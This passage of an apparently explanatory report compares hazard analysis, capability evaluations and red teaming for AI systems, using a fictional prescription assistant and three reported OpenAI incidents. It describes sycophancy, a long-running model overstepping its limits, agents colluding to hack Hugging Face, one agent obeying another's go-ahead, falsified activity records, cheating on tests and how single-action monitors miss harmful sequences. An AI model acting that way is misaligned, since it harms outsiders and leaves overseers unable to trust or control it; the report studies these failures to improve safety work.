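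In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared the two antibiotic teams' lists with three years of incident reports from the teams' hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine involved missed doses, the most common kind of failure in the reports.

A missed dose resembles the prescription assistant's second hazard, in which a patient runs out of medicine. People may overlook such cases because they think of wrong actions more readily than missing ones. The HAZOP guideword "no" and the STPA category "not given" help partly by prompting analysts to look for omissions. The company could also compare its teams' combined list with patients' complaints and pharmacists' phone calls, as Shebl and colleagues did with incident reports.

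### Systems without a fixed boundary

Analysts miss some hazards because of where they draw the boundary of the system. The diagram that Potts and colleagues gave both groups covered only the tasks that the warfarin service directly controlled. Earlier investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, and that communication with family doctors was a particular problem. Both workshops largely missed these risks. The FMEA group did discuss whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise.

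Drawing the right boundary for a hazard analysis is hard for a small clinic and much harder for a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues explain that such a model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other software it works with. Developers often assess a model early, but many harms appear only after other companies build it into their products. Under risk-management standards, organisations should set the scope at the start and revise it later, but Ziosi and colleagues question when a developer would know enough to set it at all.

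Even the prescription company could have this problem. Suppose its supplier updates the model so it can read photographs, and patients start sending pictures of their pill bottles instead of typing the medicine's name. One patient photographs her husband's bottle by mistake. The company's original analysis would have no entry for this because patients couldn't send photographs when the analysts wrote it.

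The company should therefore repeat the relevant parts of its analysis whenever the model gains an ability or a tool. The developer of a general-purpose model can't analyse every use, but it can list the actions available to an agent, such as sending an email, running code or spending money, and ask when each would be dangerous. Listing actions works less well for a chatbot that gives advice, because its only action is to answer, and whether an answer is dangerous depends on who reads it. The developer can also limit the analysis to one important use. Carlucci and colleagues got concrete results by studying only a coding agent inside an AI company.

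### Lists without probabilities

A company with a complete list of scenarios would still have to decide which ones to deal with first. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their scenarios because estimates based on public documents would give a false impression of precision.

Hazard analysts have few records of AI accidents to draw on. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most frequent or harmful ones. Past incidents are also a poor guide to what new models will do.

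Older industries have better records, but their estimates can still vary enormously. Six of the seven teams at the ammonia plant estimated how often the connection between a delivery truck and its unloading arm would break or come apart. Their answers ranged from about once in 270 years to about once in seven million years, although all the teams had the same information about the plant.

These six teams agreed much better on rankings. All six ranked the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely of their shared scenarios, and they nearly agreed on the most likely ones. The seventh team counted how many independent faults would have to coincide instead of estimating frequencies, and it ranked the same rupture among the *most* likely events. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that judging a risk requires considering how good each barrier is, not only how many there are. A rough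 ranking can therefore be useful even when the numbers behind it are unreliable, but the ranking may depend on the method.

A team's estimates of how often failures happen can also differ from what staff report. The antibiotic teams expected most of the failures they had listed to happen at least once a month, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. This doesn't prove the teams were wrong, because hospital staff don't report every mistake.

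Probabilities are easier to estimate for some AI risks than for others. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that researchers have applied to nine kinds of cyber risk. The researchers divide a cyberattack into steps, estimate how much AI would help with each one, and combine the results. Cyberattacks happen often, so the researchers have some evidence to work from, unlike for a catastrophic loss of control.

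Some decisions don't require probability estimates. Mylius notes that analysts can apply STPA in stages, starting with the losses they most want to prevent. A company can also make cheap fixes straight away, without knowing exactly how often a hazard occurs. For example, the prescription company could add a few lines of code to block renewals while a relevant blood test is pending, provided a doctor can cover urgent cases. It needs better estimates when a fix is expensive, or when preventing one hazard makes another more likely.

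### Systems that work against their safeguards

Many methods assume that nothing in the system is trying to get around its safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues rejected HAZOP partly because it assumes a clear design intent rather than an adversary. But FRAM, which they did use, has a similar limit.

This assumption is reasonable for a chemical plant, where corrosion is no more likely to start in a pipe that nobody inspects. It is less reasonable for a trained model. Vaid's coding agents, for example, sometimes wrote code just to pass a faulty test, although they were instructed not to.

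Suppose the prescription company rewards its assistant in training for completing renewals. The assistant might learn to ask, "You're not having any side effects, are you?" because patients usually answer "no" and the renewal can go ahead. It would still ask every patient about side effects, as the rules require. But if the company had used the old question to estimate how often patients fail to mention a side effect, that estimate would now be far too low. This could happen without the assistant intending any harm.

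STPA depends less than FRAM on the model behaving well. The entry "the assistant renews a medicine that a hospital has stopped" describes a command that is dangerous whatever the reason for it, so analysts can include deliberate evasion among the possible causes. They can then ask what the model would have to know or control to get past each safeguard. A check that reads blood results directly from the laboratory is safer than one that relies on the assistant's summary of them.

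Hazard analysis relies on analysts to think of the ways a model could evade a safeguard, and a very capable model might find one that they didn't. The analysis can identify which safeguards have to withstand a model's attempts to evade them, but people have to attack those safeguards to find out whether they do.

### Analysis as paperwork

A hazard analysis is also of little use if the people doing it assume they already know the answer. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had already produced a safety case for the Nimrod, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it was safe enough to fly.

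The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, was scathing about this work. According to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The inquiry's summary, excerpted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, describes the process as essentially a "tickbox" exercise. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified".

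The inquiry recommended a new approach to safety cases rather than dismissing them as useless. In his *Nimrod Review* statement (2009), Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including that one. Counting the unfinished entries would also have given managers a clear warning. Benchmarks and red teaming can become formalities too, and a meaningless high score may be harder to spot than a list of unaddressed hazards.

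An AI company whose model has worked well for a year could have the same problem as the Nimrod's engineers if a regulator or customer asks for a hazard analysis. One simple test of the analysis is what the company changed because of it. If the prescription company's analysis led to no changes in the product, either the original design was remarkably good or nobody used the analysis.

### Studying what goes right

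Erik Hollnagel, the safety researcher who developed FRAM, thinks people who study safety pay too much attention to failure. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he uses "Safety-I" for the view that safety means having as few things as possible go wrong. He proposes adding "Safety-II", in which safety means having as many things as possible go right. People constantly adjust their work to cope with interruptions, shortages and unclear instructions. Hollnagel argues that these adjustments are why work usually succeeds and why it occasionally fails, so researchers should study ordinary successful work as well as accidents.

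For example, experienced pharmacists might phone the clinic whenever a renewal arrives soon after a patient leaves hospital. If no procedure mentions these calls, analysts who work from the company's documents won't know about them. Accident investigators may not notice them either, because the calls prevent accidents. The company might then replace the clinic's phone line with a web form without realizing that this removes a safeguard.

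Leveson criticises Hollnagel's proposal in *Safety III* (2020). She argues that his account of Safety-I is a caricature, because safety engineers have spent decades trying to prevent accidents, not just studying failures afterwards. She also thinks Safety-II puts too much emphasis on people's ability to adapt and too little on designing systems that don't depend on it.

Leveson's account of what safety engineers do fits methods such as STPA much better than Hollnagel's does. Hollnagel's advice to watch ordinary work is still useful, because it could reveal the pharmacists' phone calls. But Leveson's approach is a better guide to what the company should do next. It should make sure that hospital notes reach every pharmacist, so that patients don't depend on an informal habit that a new employee may not have.

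### Hazard analysis with language models

Much of hazard analysis is repetitive, so some researchers want language models to do part of it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a 2025 position paper, proposes using them to partly automate a modified version of STPA, with people overseeing the critical steps. According to the paper, this should save time and reduce the need for experts. The paper illustrates the proposal with a running example but does not test it in an experiment.

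Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built and tested a tool of this kind. A language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates a blank entry for each of the four ways each command could be unsafe, and the model must fill in every entry or explain why it doesn't apply. This stops the model from skipping an entry, but not from leaving out a whole controller. If the model left the doctor out of the prescription assistant's control structure, the analysis would have no entries for the doctor's order to stop a medicine.

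Tetteh and colleagues had five models analyze hazards in a car's emergency brakes, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. On average, GPT-4o listed the fewest unsafe control actions per system, at 45, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed the most, at 183. Both are now old models. These counts measure the length of the analysis, not how many of the entries describe real dangers.

In a separate test, the researchers gave the tool 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as citing standards that don't exist. Adding 21 rules about good analysis raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while adding general principles about being helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Specific instructions therefore seem to help a model avoid mistakes people already know about.

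The researchers also applied STPA to the tool itself. They identified hazards such as sending out a report with unresolved errors or letting someone steer the analysis by tampering with the system's description, and used them to write eight further rules for running the tool safely. When the tool analysed its own design, two Claude models produced text matching all eight rules, while two weaker OpenAI models matched only three.

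This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the models had the rules in their instructions and the score depended on whether certain patterns of words appeared in the analysis. In one run without rules, the weaker pair matched six of the eight. Tetteh and colleagues report that the score did not rise steadily with stronger instructions, and that repeating the test did not reproduce an earlier result suggesting otherwise.

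Using several models doesn't necessarily eliminate shared blind spots. Suppose two models each list 60 dangerous scenarios for the prescription assistant, and 50 are on both lists. The overlap formula gives a total of 60 × 60 / 50 = 72. The two lists contain 70 different scenarios, so the company might conclude that only two are missing. But models often make the same mistakes, so the large overlap may only show that both models tend to produce the same scenarios.

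The company would do better to have a doctor, a pharmacist and a few patients write their own list before seeing the models' lists. If the patients mention sharing tablets with relatives when money is short, and neither model listed this, the company will have found a gap that a third model might well have missed too.

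## Failure classes compared across three AI incidents

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of three incidents, so the methods can be compared on real events. In April 2025, a ChatGPT update flattered users. In 2026, an internal model overstepped its limits during long tasks, and a large group of AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. METR has also documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

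Readers of these accounts already know how each incident ended, so the warnings look clearer than they did at the time. A fair comparison credits a method only with what its users could have worked out from information that somebody had beforehand. Identifying a hazard also doesn't prevent it by itself. The events are on record, but claims about what another method would have found are judgements made afterwards, marked by words such as "could" and "probably".

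A better test would hide the outcome from the analysts, as in some evaluations that Leveson and Thomas cite, but no one appears to have done this for an AI incident.

### The GPT-4o update

According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, combined several changes intended to help, such as making better use of users' feedback and of stored information about them.

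OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that standard pre-launch tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users before the full launch, compared their ratings and habits with those of other users, and found that they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

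Experienced staff also tried the model by hand. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than these impressions and launched the update.

The new version complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model flatter users. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

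OpenAI launched the model without any test that tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Yet OpenAI explicitly discourages sycophancy in the written specification for its models, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

A HAZOP team could have quickly identified this hazard by applying the guideword "more" to the intention "support the user", which suggests a model that supports a user's worst ideas. But people at OpenAI had already identified the problem, so a longer list of hazards would not have helped much unless each hazard had a test and someone who could delay the launch.

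STPA could probably have helped, because its analysts ask what feedback each decision-maker receives. Here the feedback came from users moments after the model had flattered them. If the model encourages a user to send their employer a furious letter, the user may well click thumbs-up and regret the letter a week later. A passage quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. An FMEA that examined each change separately would probably have missed the problem, since each change seemed to work.

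Once somebody thought of it, a capability-style evaluation could have measured the flattery. For example, testers could ask the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and see whether the answer changes to match. Red teamers posing as criminals would probably have found nothing, because the harm could occur without a criminal user. The staff who tried the model by hand came closest to finding the problem, by doing something like open-ended red teaming without an attacker.

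Even in hindsight, it's unclear whether OpenAI should have stopped the update because testers felt uneasy about it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and its account doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about the others. If they felt uneasy about every update, their unease was no reason to stop this one.

The prescription company could make the same mistake with a friendlier version of its assistant. When a patient says he feels fine and would rather skip his blood test, the assistant could agree that he knows his own body best. If patients like him gave it five stars, the company's satisfaction score would rise as they skipped more tests.

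### The long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The model's intended function was to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring, the model overstepped its set limits in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and restored it only after further work on the model and its safeguards.

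OpenAI had designed some of its evaluations for models that work for shorter periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met an obstacle, whereas this model often kept trying. Many safety controls also checked one action at a time, and each action could seem acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the length of a task can matter. Suppose a model oversteps a limit in one action out of 10,000. A test of 20 actions would show this about once in 500 runs. A session of 2,000 actions would include at least one such action about 18% of the time:

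1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

The real risk may grow faster than that, because OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering their instructions during long runs.

Hazard analysts could probably have identified this hazard from the design alone. Everyone involved knew that the model was meant to work for a long time. A HAZOP team that applied the guide word "more" to session length would have had reason to ask whether the controls still worked after several days. An STPA would have shown that a person or program approving single actions gets no feedback about what those actions are leading to. The analysts would have found it much harder to predict how often the model would overstep its limits, because earlier models had tended to give up.

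A capability evaluation as long as the real work could have revealed the behaviour, but running one would have been expensive. A red team could also have found the behaviour, though more likely by giving the model a legitimate and very difficult task than by attacking it.

None of the three methods found the problem before people began using the model. OpenAI discovered it because it had limited who could use the model and was monitoring its use, which is a good argument for releasing models in stages. All the evidence comes from OpenAI, which gives examples of the behaviour but does not report how often it occurred.

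The prescription assistant could do something similar while clearing a backlog overnight. It asks a patient whether she has been dizzy and she says yes, so it asks again in different words, then asks whether the dizziness is "really a problem", and gets an answer that allows a renewal. A careful nurse might ask any of these questions, so a checker who read them one at a time would have no reason to object.

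### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026. The same day, its investigators found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability, which OpenAI was using to decide what safeguards several models needed. The test contained 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a software weakness into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, points out that a higher score reflects a stronger ability to attack, not necessarily a better or safer model.

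OpenAI ran the test without its product filters to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), it also deliberately left off the safeguards it had built for long-running models, because the aim was to test hacking. Removing such protections is ordinary when eliciting a model's capabilities. OpenAI relied on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another to contain them, but they shared an internal service for installing software.

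METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

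Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and to several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with the models the company hosts for the public. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected.

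#### Why the agents did it

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. An agent was therefore far more likely to bring up one of these tasks than one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check their method too. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents searching for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, and no person had told them to attack anyone.

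Some agents refused to take part because they recognised that the attack was unethical. Another hesitated for the same reason but continued when a fellow agent told it to. It treated the other agent's message as permission, much as Vaid's coding agents copied cheats they had seen a reviewer accept.

#### The warnings

METR's investigation concentrated on the week of the attack, so the evidence about earlier warnings comes mostly from OpenAI's technical report:

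- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and cases of internet access that the rules did not allow.
- On 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents in the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the shared software service, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it.
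- On 7 July, after making repairs, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July response did not realise what the agents' messages meant.

STPA analysts would treat the test as the system and "resume the test" as a command. That command is unsafe if agents that are good at hacking and have few safeguards may still have a way out. By 7 July OpenAI had evidence that nearly all of these conditions held. Analysts could have named the hazard without knowing which weakness the agents would use next. OpenAI's responders had closed the known weaknesses, which is a sound way to deal with failures. But the conditions that made those weaknesses dangerous remained, because skilled agents still shared a service that could reach the internet.

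An analysis in April would have revealed less. OpenAI already knew the basic hazard, since it had isolated its agents to keep them off the internet. Few analysts would have drawn a control structure in which hundreds of agents gave one another orders.

The capability evaluation produced striking evidence of what the models could do, but it harmed Hugging Face. OpenAI says it had also tested the isolation, and the agents got through by combining weaknesses that nobody knew about. A human red team might have found some of them. Using the new model as the red team would probably have worked better, but it would have carried much the same risk as the evaluation unless the engineers had physically disconnected the network.

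#### How much anyone could have foreseen

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. That is partly fair. The attack surprised even one of METR's investigators, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* shows. But OpenAI had seen each of these factors separately. The long-running model had shown what persistence could lead to, the May messages had shown that agents could communicate, and years of research had shown that models cheat when a task rewards it. The combination was harder to foresee, and its scale was even harder.

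OpenAI's summary says that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while the technical report published the same day says they "could have".

OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in also needs some caution. OpenAI improved this monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the result shows that it can now detect a repeat, but is weaker evidence that it would detect the next incident, which may look different.

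### Nine classes of failure

These incidents involved several failure classes, meaning groups of ways to do harm that share a cause. The GPT-4o update combined changes that each seemed to work, and the launch process lacked a required check. The long-running model was persistent in a way its evaluators had not prepared for. At Hugging Face, the people harmed had no part in the test.

The ratings below are judgements about how well each method would find a typical case before release. They are based on these incidents and on studies of each method, not on direct measurement. Different teams' FMEAs differ, so "usually found" doesn't mean that every team would find every case.

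| Failure class | Hazard analysis | Capability evaluation | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty part | Usually found: FMEA goes through the parts one by one | Sometimes found: a faulty model may score badly, but the test may leave out the software around it | Sometimes found: testers notice a fault if an attack reaches it |
| Wrong or missing requirement | Sometimes found: STPA questions the design, but only in contexts that analysts think of | Usually missed: the scoring relies on the same requirements | Sometimes found: testers may cause harm without breaking any written rule |
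| Unsafe interaction of working parts | Usually found: STPA traces commands and feedback between parts, though FMEA often misses these cases | Usually missed: most tests examine one model alone | Sometimes found: testers need access to the whole system |
| Deliberate misuse | Sometimes found: analysts can name the misuse but not which trick will work | Sometimes found: the score shows what a misuser could gain, not whether safeguards would stop them | Usually found: this is what most red teams look for |
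| Unforeseen ability | Usually missed: analysts work from what they think the system can do | Sometimes found: a hard task may bring out an ability that nobody was measuring | Sometimes found: testers with a free choice of targets may come across it |
| Rare failure at scale | Sometimes found: analysts can describe a rare event without waiting for one, but not say how often it will happen | Usually missed: the number of trials is too small | Usually missed: testers see only the failures they can provoke |
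| Gradual drift | Sometimes found: FRAM can suggest how safeguards might weaken, but not whether they have | Usually missed: the result describes one version under one set of conditions | Usually missed: the exercise ends too soon |
| Behaviour that changes under test | Sometimes found: analysts can ask which safeguards depend on honest behaviour | Usually missed: the behaviour distorts the evidence itself | Usually missed: the model may recognise the exercise |
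| Harm outside the system's boundary | Usually missed: analysts tend to map only what the organisation controls | Usually missed: the score covers the task, not other people | Usually missed: testers rarely have permission to involve outsiders |

The ratings assume that people use each method well. They also depend on the product. For example, hazard analysis would work better on the prescription assistant than on a general-purpose model.

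No method usually finds the failures in the last five rows. No method usually finds wrong requirements either, but STPA gives analysts a procedure for looking for them.

#### Abilities that nobody foresaw

An analyst listing what OpenAI's agents could do would probably have written that they could install software. That was true, but it would not have suggested that the agents could also use the installation service to organise themselves. Their ability to cooperate came to light only because they used that ability during the hacking test.

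AISI had a similar experience with its test of Mythos 5. Its *Incident Report* says that AISI had not anticipated the extent or severity of the agents' actions. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had not expected them to use it to deceive anyone. One agent pressured a developer to approve malicious code, but the developer refused. Both organisations learned a great deal about their models, but neither had taken the precautions needed to do so safely.

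#### Rare failures at scale

The Hugging Face test involved at least tens of thousands of agents. Suppose each had a one in 10,000 chance of starting a message board that others could find. Among 30,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A trial with 300 agents would have had about a 3% chance of showing the same thing. One message board was enough because the agents who found it didn't have to invent it again, so a low failure rate per agent is not very reassuring when one agent's failure can spread to the rest.

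Developers can look for rare failures after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had AI models review past conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the company's specification. In one case, an assistant misunderstood an ambiguous request and gave the user code that deleted all their data. This method can find problems that nobody listed, but it depends on the user becoming unhappy, so it would probably have missed many of the conversations in which GPT-4o flattered people.

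#### Gradual drift

OpenAI says that by the April update, people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. Flattery that would only be annoying in a chat about a poem can do lasting damage in a chat about leaving a marriage. The same behaviour became more dangerous as use of the product changed, and OpenAI couldn't have found this by testing the model alone.

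AISI's decisions drifted in a different way. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The judgement may well have been right at the time. Repeated capability tests can show that a model has become more capable, but somebody still has to use the results to reconsider earlier decisions about network access.

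The prescription company would face this if patients started asking its assistant about symptoms at night, when no doctor was available. Every renewal could still be correct, so the company would notice the change only if someone read the conversations that didn't end in a renewal.

#### Behaviour that changes under test

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents behaved worse partly because of the conditions of the test, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The hacking test would therefore greatly overstate how often the product would attack such systems, and results from the product would just as badly understate the danger inside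 the company, where the agents ran without those protections.

The agents also tried to influence the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small falsified records of what an agent had done. The successful falsifications it found were all small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better ones. There was too much text for three people to read, so METR used AI models to read most of the transcripts. It warns that those models were often unreliable.

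AISI could not be certain when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or to what extent they thought the situation was fictional. A hazard analysis can help by treating both possibilities as dangerous, because a real message affects the person who receives it in much the same way whether or not the agent thought it was real.

#### Harm outside the boundary

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the test's score did not reflect the attack on the company. It discovered the attack by monitoring its own systems. Outsiders also discovered that OpenAI's agents had written to a little-used German wiki for software developers. Researchers found about 17,000 posts there, and OpenAI admitted that it had not publicly disclosed the matter, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

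The outsider can also be a single person. In one conversation that Sheahan describes, an assistant repeatedly helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry. The girl was the one at risk, but she wasn't in the conversation and couldn't give feedback on it. The review caught it only because the user became anxious while waiting for her to reply, and would have missed it if the plan had gone well for the user.

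STPA analysts can count harm to outsiders as a loss, but they first have to identify which outsiders could be harmed. Suppose the prescription assistant learns to send renewals to whichever pharmacy has the medicine in stock. During a shortage, its renewals would use up the last boxes of an epilepsy drug within minutes of a delivery, and patients whose doctors still send prescriptions by hand would find none left. The company's records would contain no missed doses among its own patients.

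## Combining the methods in a safety case

Hazard analysis, capability evaluations and red teaming each miss failures that another method can find, so a company needs a way to combine their results before deciding on a release. Engineers in older industries often do this with a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the Nimrod's manufacturer helped to produce. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

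A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that someone could dispute, such as "the assistant does not renew medicines that a hospital has stopped". Evidence can be a test result, a code review or a record of past use. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. If the evidence is 3,000 correct decisions, the argument must include reasons to think the assistant's next cases will resemble the cases it has already decided.

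A safety case can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. Engineers often make such gaps visible by drawing the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one such notation.

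### A safety case for the prescription assistant

The top claim has to state where the system will operate, for how long, and what counts as safe enough. The prescription company might claim that, over the next six months at three clinics, the assistant will seriously harm no more patients than the clinics' own staff would have harmed handling the same requests. To support this, the company has to find out how often the staff make mistakes, which it may never have measured.

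The hazards are listed below the top claim. Three appeared in the analyses above. The company has added a fourth, about privacy, after deciding that a leak of private data is also an unacceptable loss.

| Hazard | Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can read another patient's record | The assistant can open only the record of the patient who has signed in | The database decides which record to open, so the model's mistakes can't affect it | Engineers checked every line of the access code |
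| A patient has a valid renewal for a medicine that is no longer right for them | The assistant renews fewer than one in 1,000 medicines that a hospital has stopped | The test records come from clinics with the same software and include scanned letters | No wrong renewals in 3,000 such cases |
| A patient at risk of overdose has a dangerous amount of medicine at home | Getting a second supply early takes more skill and time than most people have | Code blocks early renewals, and skilled testers could not get around it | 200 hours of red teaming |
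| A patient runs out of medicine with no valid prescription | None yet | Nobody knows whether the doctors can keep up with referrals | None before launch |

The engineers addressed the privacy hazard by changing the design. Originally, the assistant could open every record at the clinic and was instructed to look at only one. The engineers replaced that instruction with a digital key that opens one record for one session. The model now can't open any other record, whatever it does, but a husband could still sign in with his wife's password, and the safety case should state that limit.

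Test results support the second claim, but only for one cause of the hazard. Pending blood tests need a separate claim with its own evidence. The argument is also incomplete because the test leaves out every note that never arrived. The company could collect only cases in which the hospital's decision eventually reached the record. To find the missing notes, it would have to compare its records with the hospitals' own lists of stopped medicines.

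Red teaming first helped improve the design and then provided evidence for the safety case. The testers discovered that a patient registered at two clinics could collect two supplies, so the company started checking what pharmacies had dispensed for any clinic. The testers then spent another 200 hours and found no way to bypass the safeguards. The claim in the table is modest because later attackers may know tricks that these testers did not.

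The last row is a doubt that the company has left open. The company can still launch if someone is responsible for monitoring the doubt and there is a set limit at which they must act. For example, the head pharmacist could get an alert whenever a waiting patient has two days of tablets left, and stop new sign-ups if this happens more than five times in a week. The doubt is also why the claim covers only three clinics.

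Some risk will remain however much work the company does. British safety law uses the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that this lets an organisation stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Suppose the assistant handles 20,000 renewals in six months. If a doctor spent three minutes checking each one, the work would take 1,000 hours. Checking only the 800 renewals for patients who had recently left hospital would take 40 hours and would probably catch many of the errors caused by missing notes. The company would have trouble defending a refusal to pay for those 40 hours, though it might reasonably refuse to pay for the full 1,000.

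### What goes wrong without the hazard list

If the company had skipped the hazard analysis and simply gathered its best evidence, it would have had 98% agreement with doctors, 3,000 correct decisions and 200 hours of unsuccessful attacks. This evidence would be true and useful, but the table would have no row for patients running out of medicine, and a reader would have no way to notice the omission. The company can write "none" in the evidence column for that hazard only because the hazard analysis identified it.

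An incomplete hazard list also limits how much confidence the rest of the case can justify. If the company thinks each of its three supported claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 15%. If it also thinks there is a 20% chance that the list lacks a serious hazard, the total doubt could be as high as 35%. More tests of the three claims could reduce the 15%, but not the 20%. These percentages are only judgements, but they suggest that another week of work would be more useful on the list than on the tests.

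Aviation has had a similar experience. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace such accidents to the requirements themselves, and sometimes further back to the hazard analysis. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not addressed the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby count hazard analysis among the most important and failure-prone steps in the process.

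They also think that companies that build products on a general-purpose model have to do this step, and that the useful question is what the model's developer can promise them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, covers the developers of the most advanced models but not the companies that build on those models. The prescription company would therefore have to write its own case. It would need the developer to promise, among other things, advance notice of any change to the model, since an update could invalidate the 3,000 test results.

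### What AI developers do

Most safety cases for advanced AI start too late, according to Feakins and colleagues. They argue that developers typically finish a model, look for dangerous behaviour, and call the model safe to release because they found none. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Feakins and colleagues also argue that the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation, which supporters often cite, is no reason to use them for AI if developers adopt the name without the methods.

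Their criticism is persuasive, but their own example shows how hard the alternative is. They sketch a case that a model will not lead to catastrophe, built around two dangers taken from existing work as illustrations: a model that hides its real aims, and a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction. They admit that it is unclear which dangers the developer of such a model should list, so the sketch shows how to arrange a safety case but not how to identify the dangers it should cover.

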